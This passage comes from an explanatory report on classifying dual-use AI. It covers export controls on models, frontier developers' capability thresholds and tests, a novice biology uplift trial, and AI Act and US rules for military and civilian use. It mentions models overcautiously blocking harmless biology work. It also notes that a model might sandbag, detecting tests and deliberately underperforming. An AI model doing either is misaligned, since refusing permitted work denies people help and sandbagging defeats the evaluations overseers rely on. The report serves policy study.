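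It is harder to say whether the entry was a good idea. Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. The export control statute directs regulators to consider whether foreign countries are developing the same technology, how a control would affect American development, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. These considerations weigh heavily against controlling a public algorithm, but less against controlling the closed weights of a leading model, which foreign users cannot download. That advantage lasts only until a foreign developer catches up.

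### Whether remote use is an export

Under 4E091, a developer needed a licence to send weights abroad, but a foreign customer who uses a model through an API does not receive the weights. Officials and lawyers have argued since the early days of cloud computing about whether such use is an export.

In its 2009 opinion, BIS told a company that rented out computing capacity that the service was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider sent no goods, software or technology to the user. The provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality, and it was not the exporter if customers sent their results abroad. An American provider still needed a licence for any service that it knew would directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or on missiles in certain countries. Being aware of a high probability of such assistance counted as knowledge.

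American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". In January 2011, BIS decided that a cloud provider did not make a deemed export when its foreign technicians could see a customer's data. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that BIS's opinions covered few situations and left the customer responsible for compliance.

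BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that people use online without downloading. Even a foreign government could use certain encryption software on an American server without a licence, because no software left the server. DeButts (2014) thought this completed the guidance for companies that sell online software to foreign customers. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* was more critical, because the foreign user works with the software exactly as if it were installed at home.

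For AI, both views have some merit. Remote use gives away less than a download, because the developer keeps the weights. But someone who wants help with a weapon needs only the answer. The 2009 opinion also rested partly on the company's statement that it could not see what its customers were running, whereas AI developers that monitor conversations for misuse can often see what their customers are asking. A developer whose filter flags a customer's questions about producing a nerve agent may gain the kind of knowledge that triggers the licence requirement.

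Congress has considered changing the law. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate referred the bill to its banking committee, where it remains, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed the bill in June as a way to stop foreign adversaries from using American chips that they cannot buy.

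The bill's wording is broader than that aim. The *Remote Access Security Act*, as the U.S. House passed it, defines remote access as a foreign person's access over a network to any "item" under American export jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary determines that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. In export law, items include software and technology as well as hardware, so the bill could let BIS require licences for foreign use of a hosted model, even if the weights never moved.

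BIS acted on chips without waiting for the Senate. In a press release on the November rule, BIS (2026) said that it wanted to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's H100, with a peak of about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the sum is:

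1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The cluster Meta used for Llama 3.1 would exceed the threshold about 22 times over. Morrison Foerster add that the total can include several data centres if they work as one, and that centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The rule attaches the licence requirement to the chips and treats remote access as a forbidden end use, but it does not declare remote use to be an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it. An American developer that lets a foreign customer query a model on the developer's own servers can still rely on much of the 2014 reasoning, unless another restriction covers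 the customer or the use.

### Controlled information in a model's answers

That reasoning has an important gap, because BIS accepted in the 2014 opinion that technology might be exported even where software was not. A language model can produce technical information on request, some of which an engineer may need a licence to send abroad.

The classification of a model's answers depends largely on where the information came from. If the model repeats a published textbook, the public-domain exemption should normally apply. If its developer trained it on a manufacturer's confidential drawings, the answers may contain controlled technology. A new design that the model generates is harder to classify, because nobody has published it and no person wrote it. The "required" test would still exclude many such answers from control. For example, a list of toxic molecules like the one from the 2022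 experiment does not include instructions for making them.

It is also unclear who the exporter would be. In 2009, BIS held the customer responsible for exporting results the customer had produced on rented machines. A chatbot's developer has a weaker case for placing that responsibility on the customer, because its own model supplies the information and the customer may have contributed only a question. BIS's cloud opinions predate such models by years and do not resolve this.

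The risk that an AI system will disclose controlled technology is easiest to manage inside a company. Suppose an aerospace firm connects an AI assistant to its controlled design files, and a foreign engineer in its American office asks the assistant about a rocket part. If the answer contains controlled technology, the firm may have made a deemed export even though no one sent a file. The sensible approach is to classify the assistant according to the most sensitive files it can draw on, and to give each user access only to the files that person is allowed to see. The developer of a public model can test whether ordinary questions bring out controlled details, but cannot check every possible answer.

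### The intrusion-software control of 2013

Drafters of export controls on AI models with cyber capabilities can learn from an earlier attempt to control hacking tools. In December 2013, the Wassenaar states added controls aimed at companies that sold surveillance and hacking products to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software that is specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective measures, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

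The control on technology caused the most trouble. Security researchers often write a working exploit to prove a flaw is real, then send the details to the software's maker so it can fix the flaw. If the maker was in another country, the researcher might need a licence to report the flaw. BIS proposed an American version of the control in May 2015 and received hundreds of comments, many from security companies and researchers. Google warned that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences.

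BIS did not put the proposal into force, and the United States returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017, the member states exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the technology control. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, with a licence exception for many cybersecurity exports.

The drafters took the usual care to keep the control narrow by including the phrase "specially designed or modified" in their definition. The phrase did not help much, because an exploit is designed to defeat protective measures whether a criminal or a defender writes it. The later exemptions worked better because they depended on what people were doing with the information.

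An entry for AI models that can "find and exploit software flaws" would have the same defect, since it would cover both the hospital's technicians and the criminal gang. It would need exemptions for defensive work from the beginning. The existing controls may already apply to some AI products. A general-purpose model that can write exploits is probably not specially designed to do so, but a version fine-tuned to generate and deliver them might be.

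### The European Union and China

The EU's dual-use rules are in Regulation 2021/821, which has applied since September 2021. The EU maintains a common control list, based largely on Wassenaar and the other international control regimes, but national authorities decide most licence applications. The regulation defines export to include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. This definition clearly covers downloads, but it is debatable whether it covers online use in which the customer never receives a copy.

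The European catch-all controls apply on the usual grounds of weapons of mass destruction and military use in embargoed countries. They also cover unlisted cyber-surveillance items, which are products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunications systems. An exporter needs a licence if the authority informs it that such an item may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. If the exporter's own checks show that the item is intended for such a use, the exporter must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. This provision might cover a system that secretly tracked people through a city's camera network, but would be unlikely to cover the detector of military vehicles. SIPRI has suggested adding facial recognition and other sensitive AI technologies to the EU or Wassenaar lists, so that exporters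 would have technical criteria to check as well as intended uses.

China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020, and detailed regulations on dual-use items followed in December 2024. They combine a control list with licences, checks on end users and a catch-all control. The catch-all covers weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and anything that may endanger China's "national security and interests". This last ground gives officials more discretion than the European grounds do. The government can also impose temporary controls on unlisted items.

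China has a separate catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, which names some AI technologies. In August 2020, China added technology for personalised recommendations based on data analysis, while the American government was pressing ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business. Such technology would be hard to classify as dual-use under the Wassenaar tests, because it has no obvious connection with any listed military item. A developer with Chinese operations therefore has to check the technology catalogue as well as the dual-use list, even for a product that seems entirely civilian.

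## Testing a model for dangerous capabilities

Export officials can often classify software from its paperwork, but a developer has to test a model to find out whether it could help someone make a weapon, and then decide what the result means. Twelve companies have published policies for doing this, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The policies share the idea of a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards.

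### From a test result to a risk level

The developer begins by specifying who might cause harm, how, and on what scale. For example, it might ask whether a biology undergraduate could use the model to make and release a known pathogen. This question is specific enough that the developer can list the skills the student would need and recruit similar people for a trial, whereas "biological misuse" is too vague to test.

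The company then sets the threshold, preferably before it has any results, because once it has a finished model and a launch date, it will be tempted to set the threshold just above the model's score. Most thresholds concern uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with the tools they already have.

Question sets are quick enough to run on every version of a model, but they only measure knowledge. Laboratory work also takes manual skill and the experience to notice when cells look unhealthy. Trials with people test something closer to the actual harm, but they can take months. It makes sense to clear weak models with question sets and save the trials for models that score well on the questions.

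A model may also score badly because the testers used it badly. To draw out its full ability, they can connect it to tools, let it reason step by step, take the best of many attempts, and test a version that has had less training to refuse. Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its tests before October 2024 lacked basic techniques like these, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Its safety policy once suggested using 1% of compute for this work, but the company now aims to match the effort that likely attackers would make. The new standard is better, but harder for an outsider to check than a percentage.

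The next step is to compare the model with existing tools, and this comparison needs a fixed starting date. Suppose a novice is 30% more likely to succeed with each new model than with the best one already available. After five new models, the novice's chance of success will have nearly quadrupled (1.3^5 ≈ 3.7), but a developer that compares each model only with its predecessor will have found a modest effect each time.

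Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out one procedure for making the final decision. In-house experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the decision.

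### The thresholds in force in late 2026

The Anthropic policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but only the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks have one for cyberattacks. The table paraphrases these thresholds.

| Developer and version | Known biological or chemical weapons | Novel weapons | Cyberattacks |
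|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Replaces the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop such a weapon | No threshold |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | "High": gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | "Critical": enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without human intervention | "High": automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. "Critical": does this against many well-defended critical systems, or devises new kinds of attack from a general goal |
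| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | Gives people with low or medium resources enough help to add severe expected harm | No separate critical level | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |

The companies' thresholds for known weapons are similar. All of them concern a model's help to people who could not make such weapons alone, so a model that reaches one company's threshold will probably reach the others'. OpenAI measures this help against the tools available in 2021, so its baseline doesn't change as newer tools appear.

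Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, last revised in May 2026, is more specific. It describes a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes but lacks world-leading experts, of whom there are perhaps hundreds worldwide. The weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These details help a tester design a realistic exercise, but there is still no score at which a model begins to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic concedes that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached the threshold.

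Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open up new routes. A model that makes an existing danger much more likely is therefore High, not Critical, however many people it might help to cause harm.

In a post it updated in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced "tracked capability levels" below its critical levels in certain domains. Intermediate levels are useful because dangerous abilities usually develop over several models, and a company that waits for the critical level may have little time to prepare.

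Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills and restricts them, although its policy sets no cyber threshold. Without a threshold, no particular test result requires the company to impose restrictions, and an outsider cannot tell whether a given result should have led to a different decision.

The companies also promise different things once a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with a High capability. For both of its weapons thresholds, Anthropic promises at least its "ASL-3" protections, which include filters on dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, and security for the weights. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists these protections among the steps Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry meet a higher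 standard, which would make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to succeed, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic calls its threshold for known weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel weapons CB-2. On 22 September, it published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, mainly because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2.

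This reasoning depends on the earlier decision, which was itself uncertain. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it described its CB-2 finding as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic again placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which people used the model on two scientific scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without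 the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited only loosely relevant research and overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work. Feasibility matters more than time saved for CB-2, because the threshold concerns replacing an expert, and unworkable plans are of little use however quickly they are produced. Anthropic's decision looks right on these figures.

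Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of such reports, agrees with it but doubts the method. Each model does a little better than the last, and the company decides that the improvement is not enough without saying what would have been enough. At some point a model, or somebody who finds a way around the models' usual failures, will make a larger jump. Mowshowitz is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". The criticism is fair, and a developer could answer part of it by publishing, before the next exercise, the feasibility score that would change its conclusion.

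Time also limits testing. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Mythos 5.2 came out less than seven weeks after Opus 5.5, which leaves little time for a serious trial with human participants between models.

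### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The trial recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates and half were from biological fields, so they resembled the people Anthropic's CB-1 threshold describes.

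The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

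The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The main outcome was completing three of them: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The rest of the data slightly favoured the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a small hindrance and more than a doubling.

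The models were least helpful in assembling DNA, where they often proposed wrong sequences and reagents. Many participants also used them poorly, and 40% never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

For mid-2025 models, this is good evidence against a very large effect on novices, but weaker evidence against a moderate one, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

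The trial by Hong and colleagues cannot rule out dangerous capabilities in later models. A newer model may no longer make the sequence errors that held participants back, and people have had more practice at getting help from AI. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. However, even a high success rate would not have shown that novices could make a weapon, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one complete project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

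Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the trial. Anthropic had released the model with ASL-3 safeguards because the company could not rule out dangerous uplift, according to a summary of its *System card* (2025). The trial does not show that this was a mistake. Anthropic had to decide before anyone had such data, and the data still do not rule out an effect that would matter if many people tried.

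### How much a pass proves

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous, meaning that it is above some threshold. The developer has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The test would give these results:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
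| Pass | 40 | 720 | 760 | 5% |
| Fail | 160 | 80 | 240 | 67% |

A pass therefore lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 5%, and a fail raises it to 67%. These figures depend on the starting estimate as well as the test. If the developer had started with an estimate of 2%, perhaps because the model was small and general, a pass would lower it to less than 0.5% and a fail would raise it to only 14%. If the starting estimate had been 50%, a pass would lower it to 18%.

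Whether 5% is low enough depends on what is at stake. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without special safeguards would cause $500 million of damage on average, and that leaving out the safeguards would be worth $10 million to the developer and its users. The expected damage after a pass is:

0.053 × $500 million ≈ $26 million

Although the model has passed the test, the developer should still keep the safeguards. Dropping them would be justified only if the chance that the model is dangerous were below 2%. Passing a second, equally good test would lower that chance to about 1.2% and the expected damage to about $6 million.

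That holds only if the tests' errors are independent, which they often aren't. If the testers failed to draw out an ability in one test, they may well fail in the next for the same reason. If poor technique reduced the share of dangerous models that a single test caught from 80% to 50%, the chance that a model that passed was dangerous would rise from 5% to 12%. A model might also detect that it is being tested and underperform, in which case it could pass any number of tests. OpenAI calls this "sandbagging" and lists it among the subjects it is still working on.

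The same arithmetic applies to the novice trial. If a model counts as "dangerous" when it doubles a novice's odds of success, the trial has a 36% chance of detecting one. Assuming the usual 5% rate of false alarms, a null result would lower a 20% starting estimate that the model is dangerous only to about 14%.

### When to classify as a precaution

A developer classifies a model as a precaution when it treats the model as having reached a threshold because it cannot show that it hasn't. OpenAI did something close to this in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and expert opinions.

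Precaution is most reasonable when a mistake would be hard to undo, as with an open-weight release. It is also reasonable when the safeguards affect few honest users, or when better evidence will arrive soon, since a month's delay does less harm than a permanent restriction.

The last condition is hard to meet in biology, because students, doctors and drug companies ask many of the same questions as someone planning harm. In August 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but had kept blocks on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that the original filter had stopped much harmless work. The change also shows that a company can keep a cautious classification while narrowing the safeguards based on it.

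Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is easier when its classification and its safeguards are separate decisions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Testing Fable with its filters on would show how well the filters work but not what the model can do.

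Developers can also be too cautious. If testers have not looked very hard, a developer can truthfully say of almost any capable model that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, but a developer that always gives this answer is no longer classifying its models. It should be able to say what test result would change its answer and when it expects to have that result.

### NIST's draft guidance and GovAI's objections

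The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has drafted voluntary guidance on good practice for all developers, titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, but there appears to be no final version. The 2023 executive order behind the guidance was revoked days after the second draft came out.

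NIST's advice follows much the same sequence as the company policies. A developer should anticipate how people might misuse a model, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, protect the weights from theft, measure the risk, and deploy the model only if the risk is under control. After deployment, the developer should watch for misuse and publish information about what it has done. The second draft added more detail on testing and on biological, chemical and cyber risks. It also put more emphasis on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools make possible.

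GovAI objected to the draft's scope and to the use of risk thresholds in deciding whether to deploy a model. The scope can be criticized as too narrow because it covers only deliberate misuse, although the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use model included escape from human control. It can also be criticized as too wide, because a small laboratory would struggle to do everything NIST recommends.

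The objection to risk thresholds matters more for classification. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. A risk threshold describes how much harm is tolerable, such as a yearly chance of less than one in 10,000 that the model contributes to a thousand deaths. Basing the decision directly on risk is appealing because risk is what people ultimately care about.

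Nobody can estimate well how many attacks would succeed because of a model. The developer would have to multiply the number of people who might try, the chance that the model makes the difference for each of them, and the chance that the attack succeeds. If each estimate spans a tenfold range, the product spans a thousandfold range. A company that wants to release its model could choose optimistic values and pass without saying anything plainly false.

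GovAI's researchers prefer to use risk thresholds earlier, to help set the capability thresholds. The developer then judges a particular model mainly on its capabilities, for which it has test results. This seems better because, although the developer still has to make rough guesses about attackers, it makes them once, before it has a product to sell, and outsiders can argue about them.

### Specialised biological tools

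All of these procedures assume a company with a safety team and a general-purpose model that answers in plain language. Many biological tools come from university groups. These tools predict how a protein folds or how a mutation changes a virus, and they often need very little computation. Training a tool with 100 million parameters on 100 billion units of sequence data would take about 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a thousandth of even the special biological threshold in the 2023 order.

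RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, published a *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* in 2025. It covers 57 leading tools in eight groups by function, such as designing proteins or predicting the properties of pathogens. The assessors considered how useful each tool's capabilities would be for causing harm, and how mature and accessible the tool was. Considering both is sensible, because a powerful method that only its inventors can operate is a less urgent concern than a slightly weaker one that anyone can download and run.

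Thirteen of the 57 tools, or 23%, were placed in the group of greatest concern. Eight of those 13 were fully open. The 23% applies only to leading tools, and the share among all biological software is probably much lower.

Such an index is better for deciding what to test than for deciding what is dangerous, because expert scores do not measure uplift. A novice might get nothing from a tool that requires a correctly formatted genome and returns a table of numbers. Experts are more likely to benefit, and so is anyone with a general-purpose model that can operate the tool for them. A developer may therefore underestimate a chatbot by testing it without such tools, and a university group may underestimate its own software by assuming that only specialists can use it.

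## Systems with both civilian and military users

A capability test gives the same result whoever buys the model, but the rules that apply often depend on the buyer. Software that finds people in drone video may face few rules on a farm and many at a border, and the EU's AI Act may not cover an army's use of it. A developer with both civilian and military customers has to classify each use as well as the system.

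### The military exclusion in the AI Act

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems insofar as they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, not the type of organisation, so a private contractor working for an army can rely on it, but a defence ministry cannot rely on it for a civilian hospital it runs.

The word "exclusively" makes the exclusion narrow. According to a recital that explains the article, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes falls within the Act, and its provider must make it comply. An army that buys such a system may still use it for defence without following the Act. If a military system is later used for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use, and the organisation using it that way must ensure that it complies, unless it already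 does.

If an army's medical corps develops software that ranks wounded soldiers by urgency and a civilian hospital later adopts it for its emergency department, the hospital has to bring the software into compliance with the Act, which lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. This may be difficult because the Act requires documentation of training data and tests that the army may have classified as secret. A police force that borrows an army's facial-recognition system may also find that its intended use is illegal, because the Act bans some police uses outright, including most real-time identification of people in public places.

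The delayed duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include law enforcement, border control and emergency triage. They start on 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The bans have applied since February 2025.

*Privacy and Cybersecurity Issues in AI-Powered Dual-Use Surveillance Systems*, a literature review from Mykolas Romeris University in Lithuania, cites legal scholars who think that few systems are wholly exempt from EU rules, because armed forces rely on private developers. This reason is weak for the AI Act, since its military exclusion also covers private developers. A better reason is that most such developers also want civilian customers. Other EU laws have different exemptions. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for connected products, exempts products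 made or modified exclusively for defence or national security, as well as any product designed to process classified information. A company exempt from one law should therefore check the others separately.

Governments might call ordinary surveillance "national security" to avoid the Act. MRU cites a 2020 judgment, *La Quadrature du Net*, in which the EU's highest court ruled that national security did not justify blanket orders to retain people's communications data. The court allowed temporary retention in the face of a serious threat, subject to independent review. The case was about telephone and internet records, but it suggests that the court would also examine a national security claim about AI.

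### A drone-vision system with three customers

Suppose an EU company sells software that detects people, animals and vehicles in drone video. Farmers use it to count cattle, border police to find people crossing at night, and an army to find enemy soldiers and vehicles.

| Customer | Main rules | Classification | Who documents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | AI Act; data protection law if people are identifiable in the video | Not high-risk | The company, in a short note of its reasons, although the AI Act does not demand one |
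| Border police | AI Act; data protection law, including special rules for criminal investigations | High-risk | The company, in a technical file on risks, data and tests; the police, in logs and an assessment of the effects on people's rights |
| Army | National defence rules; the law of armed conflict; NATO accreditation if the software runs on NATO networks | Outside the AI Act | The army, in a legal review if the software is part of a weapon; the company, in the test and security evidence that the contract requires |

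The farm version could become high-risk if the company added a function that steered the drone away from people, because this might make the software a safety component. The border version is high-risk even if it cannot recognise faces, because Annex III covers systems that authorities use in border control to detect people as well as to identify them.

The army's legal review comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The conventions do not mention AI, so the army's lawyers have to apply general rules, such as the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to the software's error rates. If the customer is a foreign army, the company also has to consider export rules on military end use.

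If the company sells everyone the same product, the whole product has to meet the high-risk requirements, because border control is one of its intended purposes. If it sells a separate farm version with instructions that limit it to farming, that version does not have to meet them. If border police bought the farm version and used it on a frontier, they would take on the provider's duties, because they would have changed its intended purpose. If they borrowed the army's drones for a week, the military exclusion would not cover that use.

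The company therefore needs to record each sale separately, naming the version, the customer and the permitted use. Without these records, it could not show that it had sold the police's copy of the farm version for farming.

### An attempt to automate the rules

Sabaliauskaite, Paskauskas and colleagues (2026), in *Automated regulatory compliance for AI systems in the security domain*, tried to automate part of this work. In their method, people first read the laws and enter each duty in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Each entry records which law the duty comes from, whether it applies to civilian or defence use, whether it concerns privacy or security, and whether it applies during design or operation. A developer can then search the database for every duty that applies to a particular kind of customer.

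The method was tried on a camera system that watches a room and raises an alarm when someone points a phone at a confidential screen. Its possible customers include company boardrooms and NATO command centres. In this trial, the defence duties for a system built for both markets mostly added to the civilian ones. However, security standards differ. Commercial encryption is enough for a boardroom, but a command centre needs NATO-approved encryption.

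Sabaliauskaite and colleagues recommend designing for the stricter defence requirements and treating the civilian product as a subset. This works for encryption, but not for the civilian duties to report personal data breaches and respect people's rights over their data, which have no defence equivalent in their comparison. A company that built only the defence version would have to add functions to meet these duties before selling the system for boardroom use.

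The database is also small. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues count 11 requirements, but their tables list only ten, because one of the four defence requirements is missing. They did not include the AI Act's risk categories, so the drone company could not learn from the database that its border version is high-risk. They also did not ask lawyers or certification bodies to validate the entries.

Open Research Europe published both the study and its reviews. One of the four reviewers approved it, and the other three approved it with reservations. Stefka Schmid of Aalto University objected that the validation risked being circular, since every capability passed and the study gave no threshold for failure. The objection is sound. The query that matches civilian duties with defence ones, for example, only pairs entries that share a code number, and the researchers had assigned those numbers themselves.

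Another reviewer, Hewa Majeed Zangana, asked what the database would do if NATO required a customer to keep data that EU privacy law required it to delete. The study offers no procedure for resolving such conflicts, which is where developers most need help. The method can currently produce a checklist and show each item's source, but a lawyer still has to decide which items apply and which take precedence when they conflict.

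### The American framework of 2024

The United States has no general AI law with a military exclusion, but in October 2024 the Biden White House issued rules for the government's own use of AI in military and intelligence work, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The framework classified AI by how it was used, so the same software could be routine in one office and forbidden in another.

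It prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer a person's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. Agencies also had to keep a human involved in actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Some prohibitions were conditional. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if trained staff oversaw the estimates and the agency had rigorously tested the system.

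Agencies could make "high-impact" uses of AI if they carried out extra checks. These uses included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, and labelling someone a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty. Before such a use, the agency had to write an assessment of its purpose, expected benefits and risks. It also had to examine the quality of the data, test the system in realistic conditions and obtain an independent review. It then had to train the operators and monitor the results. Each agency also had to make a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses.

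An agency's chief AI officer could waive one of these requirements for a particular use. The officer had to state in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the risk to safety, privacy or civil liberties, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Some flexibility is reasonable in an emergency, but each agency granted its own waivers, and secrecy might keep outsiders from seeing the reasons.

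It is unclear whether the framework is still in force. In January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to review everything done under the 2023 executive order, which had called for the memorandum that the framework accompanied. They were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy. His order did not itself rescind the framework. Guidance issued to federal agencies in April 2025 does not cover national security systems. An official who cites the framework in a record should first check whether the agency still applies it and, if so, which version.

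In a later memorandum, however, dated 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. The provision concerns the limits that suppliers may set, not those the government sets for itself, so it does not repeal the framework's prohibitions. But if the government's internal rules have lapsed, the general law is the only limit on use under such a contract.

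### Usage policies for military customers

Developers classify military use through their own usage policies and licences. Some began with a general ban and later replaced or relaxed it. OpenAI's policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company dropped that phrase but kept a ban on developing weapons. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but in November 2024 Meta said that American national security agencies and their contractors could use them. A general ban is easy to write, but it doesn't distinguish between a supply clerk's translation tool and a targeting system.

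Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon was more detailed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling on a later dispute, describes it. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov from March 2025. The policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, which the commercial policy restricted, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

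Customers may need different versions of a model. For example, in 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

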